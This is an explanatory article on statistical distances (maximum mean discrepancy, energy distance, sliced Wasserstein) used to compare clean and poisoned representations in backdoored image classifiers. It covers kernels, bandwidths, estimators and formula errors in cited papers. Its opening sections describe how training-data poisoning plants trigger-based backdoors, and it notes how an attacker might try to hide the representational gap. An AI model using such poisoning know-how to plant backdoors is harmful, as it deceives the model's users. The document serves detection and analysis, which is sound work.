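# Comparing clean and poisoned latent representations with maximum mean discrepancy, energy distance and sliced Wasserstein distance

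## What is being compared, and why not compare probability densities?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), energy distance (ED) and the l1 sliced Wasserstein distance (SW1) are statistical distances. Each takes two collections of vectors and returns one number that measures how far apart their underlying distributions are. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) develops tests based on MMD for tasks such as deciding whether gene-activity data from two laboratories can be analysed together. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) uses MMD and a sliced Wasserstein distance to compare computer-generated data with real data. Researchers who study attacks on neural networks apply these distances to the vectors that a network computes between its input and output.

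Suppose an image classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, one of which is "airplane". An attacker has tampered with its training so that it labels as "airplane" any photograph with a white square in the upper left corner. An analyst gathers 500 ordinary photographs that the classifier labels "airplane", and another 500 of other things, such as frogs and trucks, that have the square and get the same label. For each photograph, the analyst records the 512 outputs of one of the network's late layers. This gives two clouds of 500 points each in 512-dimensional space, and the analyst wants to know how different they are.

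### Representations and backdoors

A deep network is a chain of functions, f(x) = f_m(…f_2(f_1(x))), and each function in the chain is a layer. The latent representation of an input is the vector of activations that the network produces for it at a chosen layer. It is called latent because it sits between input and output. Each layer produces a different representation, so a comparison always concerns a particular layer. *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (Xia, Niu and colleagues, 2021) applies all three distances to backdoored image classifiers at three layers of each network, such as the 27th, 39th and 51st layers of ResNet-18.

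A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a pattern called the trigger. The backdoor makes the model predict a target class, here "airplane". On inputs without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning of the training data as the most studied route: the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and usually relabels them as the target class. Besides a patch, Xia and colleagues tried using a second image blended in at partial strength, a signal added to the pixels and a slight geometric warp as triggers.

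A clean sample is an input without the trigger, and a poisoned sample is an input with it, both in training and at test time. The poisoned fraction, ε, is the share of poisoned samples in the set under examination, which can differ greatly from the share of the whole training set that the attacker poisoned. Xia and colleagues used one poisoned training image for every ten clean ones. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes, so they added 5,000 poisoned images, about 9 percent of the resulting training set. All the poisoned images carry the target label. If that label is "airplane", an analyst who examines only the images labelled "airplane" has 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned samples, so ε is 0.5.

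Both sets in the example deliberately carry the same predicted class. If the analyst had compared poisoned frogs, labelled "airplane", with clean frogs, labelled "frog", much of the gap would have reflected the ordinary difference between two classes. Xia and colleagues restrict their comparison in the same way, and they concentrate on the target class because a working backdoor sends nearly every poisoned sample there. The restriction does not isolate the trigger completely, because the poisoned photographs show frogs and trucks as well as the square, and some trace of these may survive in the representation.

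### Points, distributions and samples

The word "distance" has several meanings here. The distance between two single representations x and y is the Euclidean distance ‖x−y‖, the square root of the summed squared differences of their coordinates. A distance can also compare two probability distributions. Let P be the distribution of the representations of all the clean airplane photographs the analyst might have drawn, not just the 500 in hand, and let Q be the same for poisoned photographs. The distance D(P,Q) is then a fixed number, called the population value. The analyst cannot observe it and can only estimate it from the samples, and another 500 photographs would give a slightly different estimate.

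If the analyst splits the 500 clean photographs at random into halves, both halves come from P, so the population distance between their sources is exactly zero. The estimated distance will almost certainly not be zero, because the halves contain different photographs. An estimate above zero is therefore not evidence that two distributions differ until the analyst knows how large a value chance alone produces.

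### Why densities are out of reach

Estimating the two probability densities, p and q, and comparing them is impractical with histograms when the data have many dimensions. A histogram divides each axis into bins and counts the points in each cell. As the lecture text *Advanced Analysis Methods in High Energy Physics* explains, M bins on each of d axes give M^d cells, most of which stay empty unless the data set is enormous. Ten bins on each of 20 axes give 10²⁰ cells, of which a thousand photographs can fill at most a thousand. On 512 axes, even two bins per axis give 2⁵¹², or roughly 10¹⁵⁴, cells. Clean and poisoned points would then hardly ever share a cell, but neither would two sets of clean points, so the lack of overlap would not be evidence of poisoning. Gretton and colleagues ran a rival test based on partitioning only on low-dimensional problems, because higher-dimensional ones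 had too few points per bin.

Smoother methods have the same problem. A kernel density estimate places a small bump of width h on every data point and sums them. *Beyond Smoothness (2022)* states that for this estimate to converge to the true density, whatever that density is, h must shrink as the number of samples n grows, but slowly enough that n·h^d still goes to infinity. Since h^d is the volume of a cube of side h, this amounts to requiring ever more points in every such cube. For h = 0.1 and d = 20, h^d is 10⁻²⁰, so it takes 10²⁰ samples for n·h^d to reach even 1, the same number as for the histogram.

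A worse problem is that density estimates converge very slowly in high dimensions. Gretton and colleagues give the error of a kernel density estimate, at the best possible bandwidth, as proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore requires 2^((4+d)/4) times as many samples, which is a factor of about 2.4 in one dimension, 64 in 20 dimensions, and 2¹²⁹, or about 7 × 10³⁸, in 512. Wang and Scott (2019), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation for High-Dimensional Data*, use "high-dimensional" for data with only about 4 to 50 dimensions, and *High-dimensional nonparametric density estimation via symmetry and shape constraints (2019)* says that an adequate approximation would take very large samples even in five dimensions.

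These figures describe the worst case. Real data rarely spread through all their dimensions, and representations of airplanes probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension inside the 512-dimensional space. An estimator that exploits such structure can do far better, but the analyst has to know which structure to assume. The method in *High-dimensional nonparametric density estimation via symmetry and shape constraints*, for example, requires the regions of high density to be convex, with no gaps. A set in which clean and poisoned samples form two separate clumps violates that assumption.

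Suppose, though, that somebody handed over p and q exactly. The standard way to compare them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ) dx,

the average, over points drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more likely each point is under P than under Q. If P puts mass in a region where Q has none, the ratio there has a zero in its denominator and the divergence is infinite. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q uniform on the interval from 2 to 3. KL is infinite. Move Q out to the interval from 200 to 201 and KL is still infinite, although Q is now a hundred times further away. Order matters too: with Q uniform from 0 to 2, KL(P‖Q) is log 2 while KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

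Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) point out in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that when two distributions do not overlap, KL is infinite whatever the geometry of the space, whereas MMD and the Wasserstein distance still vary with that geometry. This is a serious defect of KL for backdoors, because one might expect clean and poisoned representations to be well separated, and an analyst would like to know how far apart they are. They also note that sample estimates of KL can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distributions.

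The comparison can still work, because telling whether two densities differ is much easier than estimating them everywhere. Gretton and colleagues obtained good results with MMD on data that had far more dimensions than samples.

### Comparing without densities

The simplest comparison is the Euclidean distance between the mean of the 500 clean vectors and the mean of the 500 poisoned vectors. This works when the trigger shifts the whole cloud of vectors in one direction, but fails when the cloud changes shape around a fixed centre. For example, suppose the vectors are one-dimensional, with clean values of −1 or +1 and poisoned values of −3 or +3, each pair equally likely. Both means are zero, so the distance between them is zero even though the clean and poisoned sets have no values in common.

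Comparing the variances as well would catch this case, but distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ in shape. Gretton and colleagues illustrate MMD with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that both have mean 0 and variance 1, although the Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Bischoff and colleagues open their guide with a picture of three distributions that have clearly different shapes but the same mean and variance along each axis.

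Averaging a function over pairs of points can detect such differences without a density. In the example with −1, +1, −3 and +3, the average gap is 1 between two independently drawn clean values, 3 between two poisoned values, and also 3 between a clean and a poisoned value. If the two distributions were the same, all three averages would be equal. Energy distance compares twice the mixed average with the sum of the other two (here 6 against 4). MMD makes a similar comparison but replaces the gap with a kernel, a function k(x,y) that scores how similar two vectors are.

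The number of coordinates affects only the work of computing each pairwise value. Sriperumbudur and colleagues point out that once those values are in a table, the remaining work does not depend on the dimension. For a thousand photographs, the table has a thousand rows and a thousand columns whether the vectors hold 20 numbers or 20,000. Sriperumbudur and colleagues claim the same advantage for the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which measures the least total effort of moving one cloud onto the other. They are right about the computing, but the dimension still affects how many samples are needed. Bischoff and colleagues note that estimates of the Wasserstein distance approach the true value exponentially more slowly as the dimension rises.

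SW1 avoids that by reducing the vectors to one dimension before comparing them. The analyst picks a random direction θ of length one and replaces each vector x with its projection, the single number θ·x. With two sets of 500 numbers, sorting both and pairing them in order gives the way of moving one set onto the other with the smallest total distance. Different clouds can have the same projections onto one line, so the analyst repeats this for many directions and averages the results.

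How far can anyone trust a distance of zero? Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for a distance D that meets four conditions:

- D(P,P) = 0;
- D(P,Q) = D(Q,P);
- D(P,R) ≤ D(P,Q) + D(Q,R), the triangle inequality;
- D(P,Q) = 0 only if P = Q.

A pseudo-metric meets every condition for a metric except that it can be zero for two different distributions. The distance between mean vectors is a pseudo-metric, so it cannot detect changes that leave the mean the same. With a metric, any difference between the clean and poisoned distributions gives a population value above zero, so the analyst does not have to guess in advance what form the difference will take. An attacker also cannot reduce the value to zero by matching only the means, or only the means and variances.

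According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence (2026)*, MMD is a metric only if its kernel is characteristic, which means that no two different distributions have the same average kernel features. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but according to Gretton and colleagues, a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because it cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ only in how heavy their tails are. SW1 is a metric because the one-dimensional distance it uses is a metric.

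The analyst can only estimate these population values from samples. A two-sample test checks whether two sample sets could have come from the same distribution. It rejects the hypothesis that P = Q when the estimated distance exceeds a critical value, which the analyst can find by shuffling the samples between the two sets.

Even with a metric, no test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this with a construction that works against any test. Suppose we draw 250,000 photographs from P and let Q be the distribution that picks one of them at random. P and Q differ because Q can only produce those 250,000 photographs. If we then draw 500 photographs from Q, more often than not none appears twice, and in that case the sample is indistinguishable from 500 fresh draws from P.

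## How does maximum mean discrepancy measure a difference?

MMD extends the comparison of mean vectors. It converts each representation into a list of numbers called features, averages the features over each set, and measures the distance between the two averages. The choice of features determines which differences MMD can detect.

### From one feature to infinitely many

Take again the one-dimensional example with clean values of −1 or +1 and poisoned values of −3 or +3, and write φ(x) for the list of features of x. With x itself as the only feature, the distance is zero, as before. Adding the square, φ(x) = (x, x²), gives an average of (0, 1) for the clean values and (0, 9) for the poisoned ones, which are 8 apart. Bischoff and colleagues work out the general formula for these two features. With μ for a mean and s² for a variance, it is

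MMD² = (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (μ_P² + s_P² − μ_Q² − s_Q²)².

This formula uses only means and variances, so the distance between the Gaussian and the Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is still zero. Adding x³ leaves it at zero because both distributions are symmetric, but adding x⁴ makes it positive because the average of x⁴ is 3 for the Gaussian and 6 for the Laplace. Other pairs of distributions have the same averages for all four powers, though, and in many dimensions the list of powers and products soon becomes unmanageable. A vector of 512 coordinates has 131,328 squares and pairwise products, and about 2.9 billion products of four coordinates.

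The kernel trick makes it unnecessary to write the list out. Start with the squared distance between the mean features and expand it:

‖E φ(X) − E φ(Y)‖² = E φ(X)·E φ(X) + E φ(Y)·E φ(Y) − 2 E φ(X)·E φ(Y).

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply matching features and add up the results. For independent draws, the product of two averages equals the average of the products. So E φ(X)·E φ(X) is the same as E[φ(X)·φ(X')], where X' is a second clean representation, independent of X. Treating the other two terms in the same way and writing k(x,y) for φ(x)·φ(y) gives

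MMD² = E k(X,X') + E k(Y,Y') − 2E k(X,Y).

The features now appear only inside k, so an analyst with a formula for k never has to compute them. For φ(x) = (x, x²), the kernel is k(x,y) = xy + x²y². In the example, the three averages of k are 1, 81 and 9, which give 1 + 81 − 2 × 9 = 64, the square of 8.

Some kernels have simple formulas but infinitely many features. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

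k(x,y) = exp(−‖x−y‖² / (2σ²)),

where σ is the bandwidth. Two identical vectors score 1, two vectors σ apart score 0.61, and two vectors 3σ apart score 0.011. In one dimension its features are exp(−x²/(2σ²))·(x/σ)^j/√(j!) for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the list includes every power of x, each damped where x is large. With σ = 2, the average score in the example is 0.803 for two clean values, 0.506 for two poisoned values and 0.371 for a mixed pair. MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.506 − 0.742 = 0.567.

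### The witness function

Gretton and colleagues start from a different definition, which leads to the same number. They look for the function f whose average differs most between the two distributions:

MMD = sup { E f(X) − E f(Y) : ‖f‖ ≤ 1 }.

Each candidate f is a weighted sum of features, f(x) = w·φ(x), and its norm ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector w. MMD limits this norm to one, because otherwise doubling f would double the difference. For a given w, the difference in averages is w·(E φ(X) − E φ(Y)). This is largest when w has length one and points in the same direction as the gap between the mean features, E φ(X) − E φ(Y). The largest difference equals the length of that gap, which is the MMD.

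The function that achieves the maximum is the witness function. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

f*(t) = E k(X,t) − E k(Y,t),

the average similarity of a point t to the clean data minus its average similarity to the poisoned data. In the example with σ = 2, it is 0.432 at −1 and +1, and −0.135 at −3 and +3. The difference between these two values is 0.567, which is MMD² again.

The witness function shows where the two distributions differ, which the single number does not. Gretton and colleagues plot it for the Gaussian and Laplace distributions above, using 20,000 samples and σ = 0.5. The curve is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. An analyst with two sets of representations can evaluate f* for every photograph and look first at those with the lowest values. A low value only means that the photograph's representation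 lies where poisoned representations are relatively common, so an unusual clean photograph can have a low value too.

The witness function also shrinks more slowly than MMD² as poisoned samples become rarer. If a fraction ε of a dataset is poisoned, its mean features differ from the clean mean by ε times the gap for a fully poisoned set. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026), which uses the witness function to rank individual data points, notes that the function's values are then of order ε, while MMD² is of order ε². With ε = 0.05, the witness function is a twentieth of its size for a fully poisoned set, and MMD² is a four-hundredth.

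### Estimating MMD from samples

With m clean vectors x_i and n poisoned vectors y_i, the obvious estimate replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) − (2/(mn)) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).

This is exactly the squared distance between the two sample averages of the features, so it can never be negative. It is biased upwards, however, because the first two sums include the pairs with i = j. These compare a photograph with itself, and under a Gaussian kernel they always score 1. The unbiased estimate leaves them out:

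MMD²_u = (1/(m(m−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i,x_j) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i,y_j) − (2/(mn)) Σ_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).

The unbiased estimator of MMD² averages to the true value over many repetitions. When P and Q are equal, the true value is zero, so individual estimates fall on both sides of zero. A negative estimate is ordinary sampling noise, but it has no real square root, so an analyst who uses this estimator should report MMD² rather than MMD.

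Anyone who compares biased estimates from sets of different sizes may mistake a difference in sample size for a difference in distribution. Suppose two different clean photographs score 0.6 on average. For two sets of 500 clean photographs, the biased estimate of MMD² averages (1 − 0.6)(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.0016, which corresponds to an MMD of 0.04. With 50 photographs in each set, the corresponding MMD is about 0.13. The true value is zero in both cases.

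Both estimates need the kernel value of every pair, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of samples. A thousand photographs make 499,500 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate that uses each photograph only once, so its computing time grows linearly. For two sets of 500 it averages only 250 terms, which makes it noisier. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, compared versions of the test with linear, intermediate and quadratic computing time. They found that more computation steadily increased the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. For a few thousand photographs, the full calculation is fast enough that there is little reason to avoid it.

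The error in estimating MMD from two sets of size n is of order 1/√n. Gretton and colleagues prove a bound on this error for any kernel with values between 0 and K. With K = 1 and 500 photographs in each set, the biased estimate of MMD lies within about 0.35 of the true value with probability at least 95 percent. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors are much smaller. The bound does not depend on the dimension, so halving the bound takes four times as many photographs whether the vectors have one coordinate or 512. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, no estimator can improve on the 1/√n rate. Differences may still become harder to detect as the dimension grows, because the true MMD may shrink.

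### What the kernel responds to

The simplest kernel is the linear one, k(x,y) = x·y. Its only features are the coordinates, so its MMD is the distance between the two mean vectors. With a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian, MMD also reflects every other difference between the two distributions. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) also lists the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x−y‖/σ), as characteristic, and treats energy distance as the special case that uses Euclidean distance in place of a similarity.

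An analyst who mainly expects a shift in the mean can add a small multiple of a Gaussian kernel to the linear kernel, as *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) suggests. MMD² for the combined kernel is the sum of two non-negative MMD² values, one from each part, so it is zero only if the Gaussian part is zero. In the same paper's experiments, tests with unbounded kernels such as the linear one often needed large samples before their false-alarm rate was reliable, and bounded kernels such as the Gaussian usually did better.

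Being characteristic does not make a kernel equally sensitive to everything. Ramdas and colleagues give a formula that makes this visible. Apart from a constant, MMD² for the Gaussian kernel is

∫ |ψ_P(t) − ψ_Q(t)|² exp(−σ²‖t‖²/2) dt,

where ψ_P(t) = E exp(−i t·X) is the characteristic function of P, the average of a wave with frequency t over the distribution. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are equal, and the weight exp(−σ²‖t‖²/2) is never zero, so every difference counts for something. It may count for very little. A ripple in the density that repeats every 10σ has a weight of 0.82, while one that repeats every σ has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. No realistic sample would reveal that second ripple. The formula also offers a cheaper way to compute MMD: *KerJEPA* (2025), which applies kernel distances to learned representations, derives from it an estimator whose cost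 grows linearly with the number of samples.

Adding up Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths, for instance a quarter, a half, one, two and four times some reference value, spreads the sensitivity over several scales. It also changes the range of the result. For a kernel that is never negative and has the same value k(x,x) at every point, no pair can score more than k(x,x). The two within-set averages are therefore at most k(x,x) each, and the mixed average is at least zero, which gives

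MMD² ≤ 2k(x,x).

The maximum MMD² is 2 for a single Gaussian kernel and 10 for a sum of five. An MMD² of 1.5 is therefore 75 percent of the maximum in the first case but only 15 percent in the second, so a published value is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel. Dividing the sum by five restores the maximum of 2. Spread-out data cannot reach this maximum, because both sets would have to be very compact compared with σ. If the kernel averages 0.6 over pairs within each set, MMD² for a single Gaussian cannot exceed 1.2, however far apart the sets are.

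### Choosing the bandwidth

With a very small σ, the similarity score between any two different photographs approaches zero, and so does the unbiased estimate of MMD². The biased estimate falls to 1/m + 1/n, or 0.004 for two sets of 500, because it includes each photograph's score of 1 with itself. Two clean sets of that size would also give 0.004, so this value can't be used to detect poisoning. Gretton and colleagues describe the empirical MMD as zero at σ = 0, which is true only of the unbiased version.

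With a very large σ, every pair scores nearly 1, and MMD² approaches 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. In the example with −1, +1, −3 and +3, raising σ from 2 to 100 reduces MMD² from 0.567 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. For large σ, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x−y‖²/(2σ²). Substituting this approximation into the formula for MMD² gives ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²/σ², which is the linear kernel's result divided by σ². A Gaussian kernel with a very large bandwidth therefore responds almost only to differences in means.

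A large bandwidth σ shrinks the MMD, but it also shrinks the sampling noise, so a small MMD can still be detectable. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for high-dimensional distributions that differ only in their means, the power of the Gaussian-kernel test does not depend on σ once σ is well above the typical distance between points. However, a very large σ makes the test less sensitive to differences in shape.

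The usual compromise is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs in the combined sample. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (*Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, 2017) could not establish where the rule came from, and they note that researchers apply it in different ways. In the Gaussian formula above, setting σ to the median distance gives a pair at that distance a kernel value of exp(−1/2), or 0.61. Garreau and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−‖x−y‖²/ν²) and set ν² to half the median squared distance, so the same pair gets exp(−2), or 0.14. Others set ν² to the whole median squared distance, which gives 0.37. Readers therefore can't reproduce an MMD value if they know only that it was computed with the median heuristic.

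The median rule often works well. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared it with fixed bandwidths of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 in a related testing problem. The two extreme bandwidths had noticeably lower power, and the median was broadly as good as the best fixed choice. However, the median measures the overall spread of the data, which may be unrelated to the scale of the difference. If the poisoned representations form small, tight clumps inside a wide clean cloud, the median reflects the width of the cloud.

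The bandwidth also depends on the proportion of clean to poisoned samples. Suppose the clean and poisoned clouds are so far apart that every mixed distance is longer than every distance within a cloud. Two sets of 500 have 249,500 pairs within the clouds and 250,000 mixed pairs, so the median is one of the shortest mixed distances. With 600 clean and 400 poisoned photographs, there are 259,500 pairs within the clouds and 240,000 mixed pairs, so the median drops to one of the longest distances within a cloud. This changes the bandwidth, and therefore the MMD, even though neither distribution has changed. Taking the median from clean photographs alone avoids this problem.

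*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives a case in which the median is a poor choice even for a plain shift in the mean. Both distributions have independent Laplace coordinates with scale s, and the kernel is a Laplace kernel with bandwidth γ. The paper derives the approximation

MMD² ≈ ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² / (2sγ(1 + s/γ)^d).

The median heuristic sets γ to about s√d. In 512 dimensions, this makes MMD² about 67 million times smaller than it would be with γ = sd. This ratio shows how much the value of MMD can depend on a default setting, but it does not measure the loss of power, because the noise also changes with the bandwidth.

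### Choosing or learning the kernel from data

An analyst can instead try several kernels and keep the best. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) explains that the largest MMD is a poor criterion because it ignores the variance of the estimate. Multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without making any difference easier to detect. A better criterion is the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which doesn't change when the kernel is rescaled.

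The analyst must choose the kernel using photographs that play no part in the final test, because among many candidate kernels, some will separate any two samples by chance, even two clean ones. If the analyst reserves half of the 500 photographs in each set for choosing the kernel, only 250 in each remain for the test, and its sampling error rises by a factor of roughly 1.4. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the reserved half to learn the witness function itself, then tests whether that function's average differs between the remaining samples. This test matched or exceeded the power of the usual MMD test on synthetic data and on particle-physics data.

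MMDAgg, a widely used test, avoids splitting the data to choose a kernel by combining results from many bandwidths. It computes MMD at each bandwidth on all the data and reports a difference if any value exceeds its threshold. Each threshold is set higher than it would be for a single test, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. Finding these thresholds takes a lot of computing. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), for example, runs MMDAgg with two separate banks of 1,999 resamples. The paper uses MMDAgg as a comparison method, alongside MMD with a median bandwidth and MMD with a kernel chosen on split data.

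A deep kernel uses a neural network to learn the features. The network transforms both vectors, and a Gaussian kernel compares the results. However, the network may map two different distributions to the same features, and the Gaussian kernel then cannot detect the difference. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) therefore combines the learned kernel with an ordinary characteristic one, using a mixing weight that training cannot reduce to zero. The method needs three separate samples, one to train the kernels, one to select among them and one for the test. Because the result depends heavily on the network's random starting point, the method trains several kernels and averages them.

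*DUAL* (2025) both aggregates kernels and learns them. It combines Gaussian, Laplace and Mahalanobis kernels (Mahalanobis kernels rescale the directions of the space before measuring distance), applies them to both the original data and features from a network, and trains their bandwidths. Starting from random kernels instead of sensible defaults noticeably lowered the test's power and made its results more variable.

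These methods help an analyst decide whether two sets differ, but they make the size of the distance harder to interpret. A kernel trained to separate clean from poisoned photographs in one network measures distance differently from a kernel trained on another network, so a larger MMD in the second network does not mean that its backdoor disturbs the representations more. To compare the values, the analyst has to fix a kernel and a bandwidth rule in advance.

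## How does energy distance work, and how is it related to MMD?

Energy distance (ED) uses the plain Euclidean distances between representations, so the analyst has no bandwidth to choose. Its square is

ED² = 2E‖X−Y‖ − E‖X−X'‖ − E‖Y−Y'‖,

where X and X' are independent clean representations and Y and Y' are independent poisoned ones. In the example with clean values of −1 or +1 and poisoned values of −3 or +3, ED² = 6 − 1 − 3 = 2. The name comes from physics. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, liken data points to bodies under gravity, whose potential energy depends on the distances between them.

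### Why mixed pairs are further apart

Twice the average gap for mixed pairs is always at least the sum of the average gaps within the two sets, but the mixed average can be smaller than one of the within-set averages. Suppose every clean value is 0 and the poisoned values are −1, 0 and +1, each equally likely. The average gap is then 2/3 for a mixed pair, 8/9 for two poisoned values and 0 for two clean values. Twice the mixed average is 4/3, which is still larger than the within-set sum of 8/9.

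In one dimension, counting thresholds shows why. A threshold t separates two values if one lies at or below t and the other lies above it. The distance between two values is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate them. The cumulative distribution functions F(t) and G(t) give the shares of clean and poisoned values at or below t. The threshold separates two clean values with probability 2F(1−F), two poisoned values with probability 2G(1−G), and a clean value from a poisoned one with probability F(1−G) + G(1−F). If 90 percent of clean values and 20 percent of poisoned values lie at or below t, these probabilities are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.74.

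Twice the mixed probability minus the other two simplifies to 2(F−G)², which is never negative. Adding this up over all thresholds gives

ED² = 2∫(F(t) − G(t))² dt.

In one dimension, ED² is twice the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative shares, F and G. In the running example, F and G differ by one half from −3 to −1 and from +1 to +3, a total length of 4, so ED² = 2 × 4 × ¼ = 2, as before. If P is uniform from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform from 2 to 3, ED² is about 3.3. Moving Q to the interval from 200 to 201 raises ED² to about 399, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both cases.

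Harald Cramér introduced the integral of (F−G)² in 1928, but extending it to many dimensions through cumulative shares causes a problem. Székely and Rizzo point out that the result then changes when the axes rotate. Euclidean distances don't change under rotation, so ED avoids this. To prove that ED² is zero only when P = Q in any number of dimensions d, Székely and Rizzo write it in terms of the characteristic functions ψ_P and ψ_Q:

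ED² = (1/c_d) ∫ |ψ_P(t) − ψ_Q(t)|² / ‖t‖^(d+1) dt,

where c_d is a constant that depends only on d. This has the same form as the formula for the Gaussian kernel's MMD², with a different weight on each frequency t. In one dimension the weight is 1/t², so a ripple that repeats every σ has a hundredth of the weight of one that repeats every 10σ. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, it has about a 300-millionth. Székely and Rizzo also show that, under mild technical conditions, theirs is the only weight that makes the result independent of rotation and proportional to the units of the data.

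### A kernel made from distances

Statisticians developed energy distance and machine-learning researchers developed MMD, and for some years the exact link between them was an open question. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that ED² is the MMD² of a particular kernel:

k(x,y) = ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x−y‖.

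This is the extra distance in travelling from x to y by way of the origin. It is zero when the two vectors lie on exactly opposite sides of the origin, and large when both lie far out in the same direction. The three averages in the MMD² formula are

E k(X,X') = 2E‖X‖ − E‖X−X'‖,

E k(Y,Y') = 2E‖Y‖ − E‖Y−Y'‖,

E k(X,Y) = E‖X‖ + E‖Y‖ − E‖X−Y‖.

Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third cancels every ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ term and leaves ED². In the running example the averages are 1, 3 and 1, so ED² = 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. Sejdinovic and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the kernel, so their theorem is ED² = 2MMD². They also show that any fixed point can replace the origin without changing the result.

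ED is a special case of MMD and does have a kernel, although Xia and colleagues describe it as the case in which "no kernel is applied". The mistake is easy to make because replacing k with −‖x−y‖ in the MMD² formula gives the right answer, even though −‖x−y‖ is not a kernel. A kernel is an inner product of features, so k(x,x) is the squared length of the features of x. If k(x,y) were −‖x−y‖, then k(x,x) would be zero for every x. All the features would therefore be zero, and k(x,y) would be zero even when x and y differ.

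Like the Gaussian kernel, the kernel behind ED is characteristic for distributions with a finite mean, but it has no upper limit. ED can therefore grow without bound as two point clouds move apart, while MMD² with a single Gaussian kernel never exceeds 2.

Conversely, any kernel defines a squared distance between the features of x and y, k(x,x) + k(y,y) − 2k(x,y). For the Gaussian kernel this is 2 − 2exp(−‖x−y‖²/(2σ²)), which levels off at 2 once x and y are several bandwidths apart. Replacing ‖x−y‖ with this squared distance in the formula for ED² gives twice the Gaussian MMD². The Gaussian MMD is thus an energy distance in which all distant pairs count as about equally far apart.

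Sejdinovic and colleagues compared energy distance with Gaussian-kernel MMD on synthetic data, using the median bandwidth for the kernel. The two tests performed about equally well when two Gaussian distributions differed in the mean of one coordinate. When the distributions differed in the variance of one coordinate, the Gaussian kernel was much better, although its advantage shrank as the dimension grew and both tests became weak. Ramdas and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the two tests have the same power against differences in means when the dimension is high. Using energy distance to avoid choosing a bandwidth therefore sacrifices little power if the trigger shifts all the latent representations together, but may sacrifice more if it changes their spread.

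### Signs and square roots

The formula for ED² that Xia and colleagues print has its signs reversed. It adds the two within-set averages and subtracts twice the mixed average, which is correct for a kernel but not for a distance, because a kernel is high when two vectors are alike and a distance is low. For X = {0} and Y = {a}, with a positive, the correct value is 2a, but the printed formula gives −2a. For any two sets that differ, the printed ED² is negative, so ED has no real value. The error probably did not affect their calculations, because they report larger EDs between clean and poisoned samples than within clean ones, which the printed formula could not produce.

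Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, print the opposite combination. They replace one word of a prompt with a similar word, collect many of the language model's answers to each version, and compare the answers' embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). Their formula has the signs of ED² but averages a function they define as a similarity. If answers within each set have similarity 1 and answers from different sets have similarity 0, the formula gives −2 instead of 2. Anyone who writes code for ED can catch both errors by testing it on two single points.

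Authors also disagree about whether "energy distance" means ED² or its square root. Székely and Rizzo (2013) used the name for ED², but Rizzo and Székely (2016) define it as the root in their review, *Energy distance*. Sejdinovic and colleagues and Ramdas and colleagues use ED². The choice affects any comparison with a baseline, since a value four times the baseline in ED² is only twice the baseline in ED.

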